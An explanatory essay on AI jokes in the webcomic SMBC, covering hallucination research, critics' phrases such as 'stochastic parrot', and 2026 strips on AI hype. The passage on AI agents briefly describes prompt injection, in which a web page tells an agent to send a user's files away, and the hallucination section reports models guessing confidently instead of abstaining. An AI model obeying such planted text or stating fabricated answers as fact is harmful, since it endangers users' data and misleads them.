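# Chatbots, language models and the AI boom in Zach Weinersmith's webcomic SMBC

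## What SMBC is, and how it joked about AI before ChatGPT

*Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* (SMBC) is a webcomic by the American cartoonist Zach Weinersmith. He started it in January 2002 as a three-panel strip about college students, replaced the students with unconnected jokes that September, and began updating daily around 2005. It has few recurring characters, and a strip may have one panel or ten. Weinersmith, born in 1982, took a degree in English, worked in the film industry for about two years, and later returned to university to study physics, partly to find material. He has made a living from the comic since 2007. With his wife Kelly Weinersmith, who has a doctorate in biology, he has written two books about technologies that people hope for, *Soonish* (2017) and *A City on Mars* (2023). The second argues against hurrying to settle space, and SF Encyclopedia's *Weinersmith, Zach*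 calls its view "informed sceptical".

Most strips have two extra places for a joke, the hovertext and the bonus panel. The hovertext is a line that appears when the reader rests the cursor on the strip. According to SMBC Wiki's *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal*, it was added in a redesign of the site on 4 March 2015, and at first it only repeated the strip's title. The bonus panel is older. Fans call it the "votey" because it began in November 2006, according to SMBC Wiki, as a reward for readers who voted for SMBC in a poll of webcomics. In June 2008 Weinersmith put the panel behind a red button for everybody, and in 2015 and 2016 he drew hundreds more for old strips that had none. The site sometimes shows a bonus panel under the wrong strip. The format is still in use. In *Wants*, a strip of 4 August, Weinersmith (2026) used the hovertext to assure a robot overlord that the speaker has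 no fetish for robot overlords.

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Within months, many SMBC readers had talked to such a chatbot. Before ChatGPT, a cartoonist who wanted a talking computer had to base it on science fiction, newspaper reports, or the fairly weak software people already had. The older strips are therefore the baseline for judging whether the comic's treatment of AI changed.

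This baseline overrepresents programs that produce words, compared with the archive as a whole. The strips are images, and much of the written record of them comes from Language Log, a blog where the linguist Mark Liberman reposts comics that touch on language.

### Imagined future minds

The SMBC archive contains many robots. SF Encyclopedia lists threats from AIs, computers and robots among the comic's constantly recurring tropes, along with alien invaders, superheroes and the biblical God. It says such figures usually serve to give someone unwelcome news about humanity's place in the universe. The comic doesn't need to explain how an AI of this kind works, because its role is to view humanity from above, which God could do equally well.

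The wrench strip has more to do with machines. It circulated under the heading "A Short History of Tool Use", and its number in the archive, 2460, puts it somewhere around the turn of 2011 to 2012. The history has four stages:

1. A human applies a wrench to a rock.
2. A human applies a chain of interlinked wrenches to a tower.
3. A human applies a chain of interlinked wrenches to their own head.
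4. A chain of interlinked wrenches forms a loop.

In the strip, people first use tools on the world, then bigger tools on bigger things, then tools on their own minds. In the last stage, tools work on tools, and the description no longer mentions humans. This fits an old idea about AI called recursive self-improvement, in which a machine good enough at designing machines could redesign itself, the new version would be better at the job, and the cycle would repeat. One reader reasonably doubted that anyone who didn't already know the idea would find it in the drawing. The strip alludes to self-improvement but doesn't address whether it will happen, or how fast. The joke behind the red button changes the subject, placing the discussion site Reddit "somewhere between 2 and 3".

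Another older strip, about a machine rebellion, started a small argument among readers who worried about the risks of AI. One presented it as an outsider's uninformed view of the danger. Another replied that it looked like a parody of science-fiction tropes about rebellion and probably wasn't meant to say which futures are plausible. The second reading assumes less about the cartoonist's beliefs. A joke about a robot uprising needs readers who have seen films about one, but it works equally well whether the cartoonist expects an uprising or thinks the idea is silly.

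### Weak programs, oversold

The software that people could actually use in those years was much less imposing, and SMBC made fun of that too. In a strip from about the beginning of June 2018, a program supplies the words for a courtship. There is no transcript of the panels, but Liberman's commentary, *AI Cyrano* (2018), gives the outline: the words come from a Markov chain, and the woman is unimpressed. (The Cyrano of the title is the hero of Edmond Rostand's play, who composes love letters for a handsomer and less eloquent man.)

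A Markov chain used this way picks each word based only on what tended to follow the last word or last few words in some collection of text. Neighbouring words fit together, but the sentence as a whole loses coherence. Liberman thought the woman was right to be unimpressed, since this was "Old Technology". He traced the idea to the mathematician Claude Shannon, who published a series of approximations to English in 1948, and dated the first working programs to 1972 or earlier. He suggested that somebody courting in 2018 should use something like an LSTM, a type of neural network that can carry information forward over longer stretches of text.

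So the strip made fun of a method that was seventy years old. In its defence, a commenter named Garrett Wollman pointed out that most Twitter bots were still Markov chains, because easy tools existed for building them. The joke was quite accurate about the bots people met online, though badly out of date about research.

"How AI Reporting Works", from 9 October 2021, mocks the people who describe such programs to the public. It is the best documented of these strips. Liberman (2021) reposted it a day later in *How AI Reporting Works*, and a commenter, Pau Amma, transcribed every panel for people who use screen readers. A red-haired man in a maroon polo shirt sits with a computer, a grey box shaped like a pointed arch with a short antenna on top. It has scanned all of human literature, and he asks it to "make a novel statement about life". The computer produces gibberish for eight panels.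 In the ninth it says "People like pie", and the man jumps up and shouts "Oh my God!"

The tenth panel is the front page of a newspaper. The headline says that machine intelligence "comprehends human desires". It appears above a picture of the computer and the quotation "This thing will change everything", which is attributed to the "man who invented thing".

The joke is mostly about selective reporting. Only one of the computer's nine attempts was a sentence. A program that understands nothing could manage that with enough tries, but the newspaper's readers hear only about the success. The strip vaguely reminded one commenter, David L, of a Monty Python sketch about horoscopes, and another, John Swindle, found the lines. In the sketch, a listener says "It's very good about the spectacles" of a horoscope that describes a person who wears spectacles, has green, scaly skin and teeth that can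 bite through rock, and lives in arid sub-tropical zones.

The newspaper's headline also claims comprehension of human desires, which "People like pie" doesn't show. The only person quoted is the inventor, who has an interest in saying that the invention will change everything. A commenter on Liberman's post offered the *Odyssey* as the earliest example of the genre, citing the ships of the Phaeacians, which need no pilots because they understand what their crews are thinking. The speaker in that passage is the king of the Phaeacians, who, like the inventor, is praising something of his own.

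In the bonus panel the computer gloats that the fools have not realised how many of its coherent phrases are "verbatim from training data", meaning copied word for word from the text it learned from. The man had asked for a *novel* statement, so even the one about pie no longer counts as a success. The panel also turns a weak program, which needed nine tries to produce three words, into the scheming robot of the science-fiction strips, with a secret, a plan of sorts and some contempt for its makers.

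The hovertext reads, "I've been told we're now down to only 4 gibberish panels." The strip has eight, so the computer would now produce a sentence on its fifth try instead of its ninth. This secondhand report is the only sign in the strip that the programs are improving.

Liberman called all this "somewhat unfair, but still funny". He did not say what was unfair about it, and when the first commenter asked, nobody answered. He most likely meant that the gibberish was out of date. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020, could already write whole paragraphs of grammatical English, and the serious complaints were about whether those paragraphs were true or reflected any understanding. If so, he had made much the same objection to the courtship strip three years before. He may instead have been defending reporters, not all of whom take the inventor's word.

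At least the criticism of reporting survives the first objection. A journalist who prints the best of five answers misleads readers just as one who prints the best of nine does. A fluent program arguably makes this worse, because the bad answers no longer look bad and it takes some work to notice that someone selected the answer.

### Human failings shown up by machines

In some of the older strips, the machine is hardly the target of the joke. The strip of 18 August 2019 explains how AI really works. Liberman reposted it the same day in *Where the magic happens* (2019), and the comments there make clear that the strip involves Google and that damned souls do the work in Hell. One commenter, Martha, thought "damned" was only an intensifier until she read the whole strip. The hovertext extends the idea to a competitor: "Later, Amazon conquered Heaven and we got The Cloud."

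Liberman thought the idea "obvious in retrospect" but apparently new, though some of his readers doubted that it was new. Gregory Kusnick pointed to Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), in which a neurological treatment turns people into tireless workers with no will of their own. Users speak requests into a headset and the workers carry them out, which looks like AI from the outside. Another reader mentioned Charles Stross's Laundry novels, in which people bind demons to do similar work.

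Mark Hughes made the more interesting objection that the thing already exists. Mechanical Turk is Amazon's marketplace for small tasks that software does poorly, where customers pay people a few pennies per task. Hughes said the workers are mostly poor and far away, and that customers already care so little about them that moving the work to Hell would make almost no difference. Another commenter, Andrew Usher, found the idea plainly unserious. It is unserious as theology, but it works as a joke about labour whether or not the software improves. It describes fairly exactly a clever-looking service that relies on many unseen people, run by a company that does not much mind who they are.

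The target of the autoreply strip of 1 June 2019 is less obvious. The only text on record from the strip is its hovertext, quoted in *Self-aware autoreply*, a post by Liberman (2019). The hovertext raises the possibility that autoreply, the software that answers messages on a person's behalf, might be constantly becoming self-aware and immediately shutting down its higher mental functions "out of pure revulsion". SMBC here gives a science-fiction mind to a mundane program. The cause of the revulsion is unstated, but the most obvious candidate is the correspondence, messages so empty that a machine can answer them. In that case, the joke insults the people who write them.

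The remaining comic, "align", is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually value. Again, only the hovertext has a written record. It proposes that "we" must "create new bigotries faster than they can learn to live in harmony". Without the panels, it is hard to be certain who "they" are. If they are the machines, the plan is presumably to keep them divided, since AIs that have picked up human prejudices will be too busy despising one another to unite against anybody. If they are people, somebody is trying to keep humanity quarrelling, for a reason the line doesn't give. On both readings, the bigotry comes from humans. This is a sour answer to the usual hope that machines will share our values, because those values may include bigotry.

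The date of "align" is also uncertain. According to SMBC Wiki, SMBC identified its strips by date until the redesign of March 2015 and by title afterwards, so "align", which has a title, cannot be older than that. The hovertext at first only repeated the title, so a strip with a proper joke there is probably somewhat later still. The line itself doesn't narrow the date further, because people were discussing alignment under that name both well before ChatGPT and after it. The strip could have appeared before or after November 2022, so it isn't evidence of how the comic joked about AI before ChatGPT.

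## Two strips of 2023: the universe as a language model, and insults for an AI

SMBC ran "llm" (short for "large language model") on 4 June 2023, twenty months after "How AI Reporting Works". The computer in the earlier strip needed nine tries to produce a sentence, and in "llm" a program of the same general kind produces the universe. SMBC Wiki's *Llm* has a transcript that software extracted from the image. Somebody asks God why the universe is so fundamentally weird, and God answers that it is just a large language model. It outputs a moment, checks that moment and makes another, then checks both and makes a third. God explains that the universe "doesn't try to make sense" and only tries to be consistent, like an eternal game of improvised theatre. If matter has already acted like both a particle and a wave, the program reads through the history so far and finds a next moment that keeps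 things moving.

### How the universe picks its next moment

God's account is close to how a language model really writes. Take the unfinished sentence "The dog chased the". A model gives every word it has available a probability of coming next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Suppose there are only three candidates:

- "cat", with a probability of 0.6
- "ball", 0.3
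- "bishop", 0.1

The program draws one of them at random according to these odds. It gets "cat" six times in ten, but suppose this time it gets "bishop". It adds the word to the text and runs again on "The dog chased the bishop", which yields new probabilities, perhaps 0.5 for "into", 0.3 for "up" and 0.2 for "because". It keeps drawing and adding words until it draws a marker that ends the text. The program never removes a word it has added, so the bishop stays in the story.

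In the strip, moments stand for words and the history of the universe stands for the text. Wave-particle duality corresponds to the bishop, an odd thing that has already happened and that every later moment must be consistent with.

This program also differs from the Markov chain in SMBC's 2018 courtship strip because it reads the whole history. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a trigram model, the dominant kind in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose the model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind", but both prompts end in "out of", so the model can't tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time.

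The jokes about money reflect ChatGPT's pricing in the spring of 2023. When the questioner asks whether God could have made a more sensible cosmos, God replies, "I didn't want to pay for the premium version." At the time, anyone could use ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 for free, while ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, included the stronger GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. The hovertext calls God's model "cosmos-3.5" and says the best it can do is a universe "that's classical at low speeds". This is a fair description of our universe, where Newton's common-sense mechanics works well for slow objects but only Einstein's relativity gives the right answers near the speed of light.

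In the bonus panel, somebody has heard that premium has a really cool "entropy-reversal plugin". Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services, and OpenAI had opened them to paying subscribers in May. Entropy is, roughly, disorder, and the total in a closed system practically never goes down. The panel will also remind some readers of Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956), in which people keep asking a computer how to reverse entropy until it finally works out the answer and says "Let there be light". It is unclear whether Weinersmith had the story in mind.

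Webcomics had portrayed God as a shoddy engineer before. In an older xkcd strip, a man dreams that the gods made the universe in the elegant programming language Lisp, and God admits that they "hacked most of it together with Perl", a language better known for quick fixes. In SMBC, God is a stingy customer instead of a programmer.

The analogy works fairly well as physics. Quantum mechanics also gives only probabilities for the result of a measurement; one result occurs, and whatever comes later has to agree with it. But wave-particle duality isn't a patch, because a single mathematical theory covers both behaviours, and physicists use it to predict results in advance, which improvisers can't do. Physics in its usual form also doesn't need to reread the history. The complete present state of a system is enough to fix the odds for what comes next, so in that respect the universe is more like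 the Markov chain.

God also leaves out training, and the strip has no earlier universes for this one to learn from. Training adjusts a language model to give higher probability to the words that people wrote. It doesn't aim directly at consistency, but the model becomes consistent and sensible to the extent that doing so improves its predictions.

The most important practical difference is that a universe can't be wrong, because whatever moment it produces next is what happened. When a language model outputs somebody's birthday, that person already has one, and the model's date may not match it.

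### Fluent and false

When a model confidently states a wrong birthday, people call it a hallucination. Kalai and Nachum work at OpenAI, and their paper begins with questions about Adam Kalai. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, and each one made up a title. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, but the real year was 2001.

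These answers are consistent in the sense God means, since the title suits the field, and the university and the year suit the title. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all, so a system that generated whole paragraphs at once would have the same trouble. The strip's improvisation theory suggests that errors arise because once a model has written "Adam Kalai was born on", only a date can follow. Kalai and colleagues think this is a minor factor, because human speakers also produce one word at a time.

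Their proof turns writing into a quiz. Half the statements in the quiz are valid ones from the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the quiz if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in the quiz − two corrections.

The first correction is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones. It is tiny for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The second correction measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that it rates as likely and the share of real text that it rates as likely. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate text, tends to make this difference small.

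So a model should do well where the truth follows a pattern and badly where it doesn't. Language models seldom misspell, because spelling has patterns. Birthdays don't, though a model can still learn Einstein's because it appears so often in the training text. An ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model will get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong just after pretraining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain summary of the paper, compares this to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could learn to do, however advanced.

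Later training could still teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. On 100 questions where a model has a 20% chance of guessing right, a model that always guesses scores about 20 and makes about 80 false statements, while one that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements and scores zero. Even guessing a birthday at random, which is right once in 365 tries, scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

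Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. At t = 0.5 the penalty is one point, so the 20% guess now scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, and the model does better to abstain. The penalty is three points at t = 0.75, although the paper gives two, and nine at t = 0.9. A guess raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than t.

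The usual score counts only right answers, and figures from OpenAI show how misleading that can be. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The usual score ranks the older model first, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

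This doesn't prove that scoring causes hallucination, since the two models also differ in other ways. Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about it, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Benchmarks may not be the only cause, either. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to the human raters whose preferences help train chatbots. They often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a new scoring rule for benchmarks wouldn't remove that incentive.

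Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its index, AA-Omniscience, runs from −100 to 100 and works much like the proposed rule with t = 0.5. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most right answers, 68%, up from 57% for the best model that spring. But its index was only 46, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong and declined about 10%. So when it didn't have the answer, it guessed roughly two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers but led the index with 54 because it was wrong much less often. The questions are difficult and come from specialised fields, so the rates are a poor guide to how the models handle everyday requests.

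Progress looks slower in a narrower test. Programmers build on packages of code that other people have published. A model that writes code will sometimes call for a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can exploit this by publishing a malicious package under that name. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five models invented between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages they mentioned. The best model in a comparable test in 2024 had invented 3.59%. But the five didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and some were small and cheap.

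*PhantomBench* (2026) reports the finding closest to the strip. Six smaller open models went along with a made-up thing 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A question about meaning assumes there is something to explain, and the models often answered as if there were, much as improvisers accept a premise and carry on.

### Criticisms as insults

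A strip from around the start of November 2023 turned terms used by critics of language models into insults. Its hovertext reads, "You catastrophic forgetter! You opaque box! You absolute Chinese room!" The strip's title and dialogue have no written record, since Language Log's *AI insults* (2023) reproduces the panels as images and nobody in the comments typed them out.

In the comments, the linguist Ben Zimmer listed sources for the insults in the panels. "Stochastic parrot" comes from a March 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and co-authors, and "blurry JPEG" from an essay by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang in the *New Yorker* of 9 February 2023. Zimmer also listed a tweet of 19 February 2023 by the programmer Stephen Diehl, but the phrase from it is unrecorded.

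Language Log also asked GPT-4 for some really good insults. GPT-4 recommended kindness and understanding, then offered a few mild ones, such as "You're not stupid; you just have bad luck when thinking." One commenter, Seth, thought the critics' phrases made fantastic insults because people typically mean them as derogatory. Bender disagrees, at least about her own phrase. In an article quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, she told Zimmer that believers in human-level AI take it as an insult to machines "that they have anthropomorphized". The strip's joke depends on anthropomorphizing the AI, which may or may not be a mistake, because an AI that understands nothing, as "You absolute Chinese room" implies, wouldn't understand the insult.

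**Stochastic parrot.** "Stochastic" means governed by chance, from a Greek word for guesswork. Bender's paper describes a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, but "without any reference to meaning" (quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Stochastic Parrot*, 2023). Four days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" (mentioned in Languagehat's *Linguist vs Chatbots*). In January 2024 the American Dialect Society made "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of the year, ahead of "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "hallucination".

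"Stochastic" is still accurate, because models still draw their words by chance, but "parrot" is now less apt. *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post of March 2023, already objected that such comparisons suggest rote memorisation, despite evidence that models can learn general algorithms and use internal representations of the world. An example from Kalai and colleagues shows what has changed since. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in all ten trials. Part of the difficulty is that the model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, one. It still produced one token after another, but the tokens carried out a procedure. This doesn't settle whether such a system *understands* anything, and the parrot paper's claim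 about meaning doesn't depend on letter counting.

**Blurry JPEG.** A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail from a picture, and the computer that opens it fills the gaps with something plausible. On the day Chiang's essay appeared, Willison (2023), in *Thursday, 9th February 2023*, summarised it as saying that ChatGPT is a lossy compression of a vast amount of text and fills the gaps with grammatical guesses. Chiang thought that the blur makes the program look better, since a student who rephrases a textbook seems to understand it better than one who recites it. A reader on the forum MetaFilter, in the thread *ChatGPT is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), posted a paragraph that agreed with him about this "illusion of understanding", and added that ChatGPT had written it. The phrase was still in use two weeks before the strip, when Naughton (2023), in *Wednesday 18 October, 2023*, called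 it "maybe a bit too generous" and preferred blurry JPEGs of stereotypes.

Of these criticisms, Chiang's JPEG comparison explains hallucination best. Much like the birthday theorem, it implies that a fact that appears everywhere in the training data survives compression, while a fact that appears once is likely to be replaced by something plausible but inaccurate. This still holds in late 2026. The comparison doesn't fit when a model works something out, because a blurred photograph doesn't get sharper if the computer spends longer on it. It also doesn't account for abstaining, since a JPEG never leaves a patch blank where detail is missing.

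**Catastrophic forgetting** happens when training a neural network on something new overwrites something old. It can happen because the network keeps everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989, with a small network that learned to add one to a number and lost the skill while learning to add two. The problem remains, but developers have largely worked around it. They mix old material into new training, and the model that the public uses generally has fixed weights, so a conversation can't overwrite anything or teach the model anything lasting. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on new facts at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

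Many AI agents therefore remember by taking notes. In *The marionette theater of AI*, the literary scholar Underwood compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and writes everything down. Underwood adds that the agents sometimes forget to take notes. The insult still applies to them, but for a different reason.

**Opaque box** is a variant of the more common "black box." Engineers know how they trained a model and can inspect every weight, but there are billions of weights and no explanation of what each one does. Some of this opacity has lifted. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) examines the internal mechanism by which small open models come to answer a question or abstain. A moderate adjustment cut the rate of false answers from 38.0% to 14.7% in one model, Qwen 4B, but only from 43.3% to 40.9% in another, Gemma 4B. In most of the ten models, a much stronger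 adjustment undid nearly all of the gain. Researchers can now find some of the mechanisms that control a model's behavior, but they can't reliably predict what adjusting them will do. Secrecy is a separate cause of opacity. In the same month as "llm", the programmer Simon Willison (2023) complained that it was "infuriatingly hard" to learn how closed models train on what users type into them, and better tools for examining a model's internals won't help with that.

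The **Chinese room** is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in messages in Chinese, and he follows the rules for manipulating the symbols to produce replies that persuade them he understands the language. He doesn't, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, since it too only follows rules for symbols. The usual objection is that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

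SMBC had already made fun of the Chinese room argument itself in an October 2015 strip. The SelfAwarePatterns blogger, who thinks the thought experiment only confirms whatever its audience already believes, praised the cartoonist in *SMBC* (2015) for showing how ridiculous it is. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* also expresses doubt that it proved anything conclusive about AI. Doctor Science, a commenter on the insults strip, had a more basic complaint, that the thought experiment treats Chinese as a string of meaningless squiggles.

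Another commenter, Randy Hudson, quoted the best-known reply, from Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Dennett imagined the room explaining a joke, and argued that a program that could do this would need many layers of knowledge about the world, its own replies and the person it was talking to. Searle never denied that a program could have all this, but his story encourages people to picture a man shuffling cards, who obviously doesn't get the joke. Dennett thought that when people consider the full program, it's no longer obvious that nothing in the room understands.

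In 1991 readers had to imagine such a program. Now anyone can ask a chatbot to explain a joke, and it usually can. This helps Dennett's argument by removing one reason readers might picture too simple a program. It doesn't refute Searle, who supposed from the start that the replies were as good as a native speaker's.

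## Strips on AI hype, academic work and writing

In a strip of late May 2026, a man in a suit stands on a stage with his arms outstretched and tells a crowd that AI will make apps unnecessary. He promises "a single terminal from which you can find anything you want". "That used to be called the internet!" answers a heckler. The man in the suit yells "Seize him!", and the heckler flees with robots behind him and drones overhead. In the bonus panel the cartoonist himself shouts at the stage, "Bring back Memepool!" (Memepool was a group weblog, started in 1998, whose contributors posted links to odd things they had found online.)

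SMBC had already mocked a salesman in "How AI Reporting Works", but in that strip the machine could barely produce a sentence and nobody questioned its inventor. In 2026 the robots and drones work alarmingly well, and the heckler doesn't doubt that the terminal will work too. He complains that people already had one. Around 2000, people could find nearly everything online with a search engine and reach it through a single program, the web browser. Smartphones later moved much of this into apps, each with its own login and search box. The man on the stage offers to remove an inconvenience his own industry introduced, and he presents the result as new.

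### One terminal for everything

Real executives make this pitch. In February 2024, Tim Hoettges, the head of Deutsche Telekom, unveiled a concept phone without apps at a trade fair in Barcelona and predicted that in five to ten years nobody would use apps on a phone. In *Will AI soon kill off the humble app?*, Meyer (2024) disagreed. The earliest date Hoettges gave is still more than two years away, so it is too early to judge his prediction.

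Lloyd (2026) published a fuller version, *I spent 8 years building Google Sheets*, about two weeks before the strip. He reported that his team had built a working clone of Google Sheets in a few days, while the original took dozens of engineers several years. If apps are that cheap to build, he argued, they are worth less, and the value moves to the underlying data. His company already uses its own interface to the data in a hiring platform it pays for, and will probably not renew. Lloyd expects people to describe what they want to a "meta-app", which then builds a tool for that one need. He runs a company, Warp, that sells software of this kind. He admits that the clone isn't as good as the original and expects some services, such as Spotify, to survive.

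Lloyd has the best answer to the heckler because he talks about getting things done, while the man on the stage talks only about finding them. If somebody wants to move a company's website off the software that manages it, a search engine returns a list of pages, and the person has to read them, choose a method and do the work. An AI agent, a language model that can run searches and operate other software, can search, read the results, refine the search, write the code, run it and fix what breaks. Warp's creative director, who can't write code, moved the company's old website by describing what he wanted. In 2000, even with the internet, he would have had to hire somebody to do it.

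Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, a danger that search engines mostly didn't bring. A web page can contain text meant for the agent, such as an instruction to send the user's files somewhere, and the agent may follow it. One reader who discussed the strip online liked how a small model refined its search terms, but wouldn't let any model browse freely because of this risk.

The heckler could make a stronger case about finding things. The cartoonist Jen Sorensen had made a similar complaint nine months earlier in *Web's End* (2025). In a note to the cartoon, she cited a Pew Research Center study of the AI summaries that Google places above its search results, and warned that the loss of visitors could be calamitous for news sites. Pew found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced a summary and in 15% of those that didn't. Some of that gap may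 come from differences in the questions, since Google doesn't summarise every kind. But if summaries cause much of it, the single terminal takes visitors away from the sites that supply its answers, while the old internet sent people to those sites.

The strip itself shows one way around this. Its image ended with a banner advertisement, which reached people who never visit the cartoonist's site, though it wouldn't reach anyone who had a chatbot describe the strip. The banner filled a quarter of the comic on one reader's phone, and readers on the forum where the strip circulated argued more about it than about AI.

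### "PhD-level" intelligence

At about the same time, SMBC ran a strip that Liberman (2026) reposted on 28 May in *PhD-level intelligence?*. No transcript of its dialogue is available. In the hovertext, Weinersmith calls the strip the sort of joke you make before realising that people in the field have "probably been saying it verbatim for 20 years".

Judging by the comments, the strip probably combines a powerful computer with the poor rewards of academic life. One reader was reminded of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film in which a defence computer takes over the world. Another, David Marjanović, asked, "Benefits? There are benefits outside?", and a third suggested that there might be for computer scientists. The phrase "PhD-level intelligence" comes from Liberman's title and may not appear in the strip, and his titles may not reflect what a strip is about. In Language Log's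 *ChatG(eppetto)P(inocchio)T* (2025), he connected a strip about Pinocchio with language models, but a reader pointed out that it worked perfectly well as a joke about philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that act like people but feel nothing.

The phrase comes from AI companies, whose claims became broader as they repeated it. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student and said the next generation would have PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks". That September OpenAI said a coming update to its o1 model performed similarly to PhD students on difficult benchmark tasks in physics, chemistry and biology. In July 2025 Elon Musk said Grok 4, from his company xAI, was better than PhD level in every subject, at least on academic questions. A month later Sam Altman compared using GPT-5 to talking to a PhD-level expert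 in anything.

Stephen Goranson, one of Liberman's readers, found the phrase in a programmers' magazine from 1994 and 1995, before any of these companies existed. What was probably an advertisement credited a debugging program with "PHD-level intelligence" against "the most insidious bugs". Another reader linked to a humour piece on the website McSweeney's, in which ChatGPT now has PhD-level intelligence "and the poor personal choices to prove it".

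By late 2026, "PhD-level" understates AI models' abilities in some respects and overstates them in others. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Very few people with a doctorate in mathematics ever prove anything so important. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In the research tasks, the models had weaknesses that many doctoral supervisors have probably complained about in students: they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and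 had trouble picking out the key findings.

Part of the reason is probably that a computer can check a proof, so a model can try many approaches and discard those that fail. Nobody has a comparable check for whether a report picked out the right finding, and a doctorate is supposed to show that its holder can judge such things without one.

AI companies have meanwhile adopted grander terms. In *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos*, a September 2026 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Emily Bender, who co-wrote the stochastic parrot paper, and her co-host Alex Hanna criticize several such manifestos. Altman had announced in August that we are already in "the Singularity", the moment when machines improve so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg had published long posts about "superhuman AI".

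On 24 July 2026 SMBC ran a strip about an oral exam in linguistics, which seems to test whether the candidate can hear phrases like "literally figurative" without correcting anybody. The hovertext adds that in the final round "they pelt you with eggcorns" (mishearings that make a kind of sense, such as "eggcorn" for "acorn"). The strip has no evident connection with AI, but the previous day's did, and Language Log's *Linguistics PhD oral exam?* (2026) suggested a link between the two, because quite a few recent linguistics PhDs are taking jobs in AI alignment.

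Another academic strip, *Reactions* (18 October 2026), is tagged "ai". Its hovertext reads, "Meanwhile the Engineers are just lighting themselves on fire to see what happens." The "meanwhile" implies that the panels show other groups, perhaps other university departments, reacting to something. Only the hovertext and tag are recorded in writing, so it is unclear what they are reacting to.

### Preachers and poets

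A strip of 8 July 2024 may also be about the Singularity. Language Log's *Another meme collision* (2024) transcribes only the strip's hovertext, "Wishing I had just taken this job instead of joking about it", and refers readers to Ray Kurzweil, the inventor best known for predicting the Singularity. The first comment is a pun on "abbot" and "bot", and the discussion soon turns to whether AI could replace the clergy. The colliding memes are therefore probably AI and religion. The job in the hovertext could be some sort of priesthood, but nothing confirms this.

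In the comments, bks called preachers the "low-hanging fruit" for language models, because in preaching hallucinations are "a feature, not a bug". Benjamin Orsatti answered that AI can't pray. Philip Taylor then had ChatGPT write a sermon against fornication, a second one in British English that cited only the King James Bible, and a third in Latin. Marjanović was delighted to find "delve", a word ChatGPT often used at the time, in the first sermon. When bks asked how many of the roughly 500,000 clergy in the United States could write better than ChatGPT, Orsatti estimated about 499,988.

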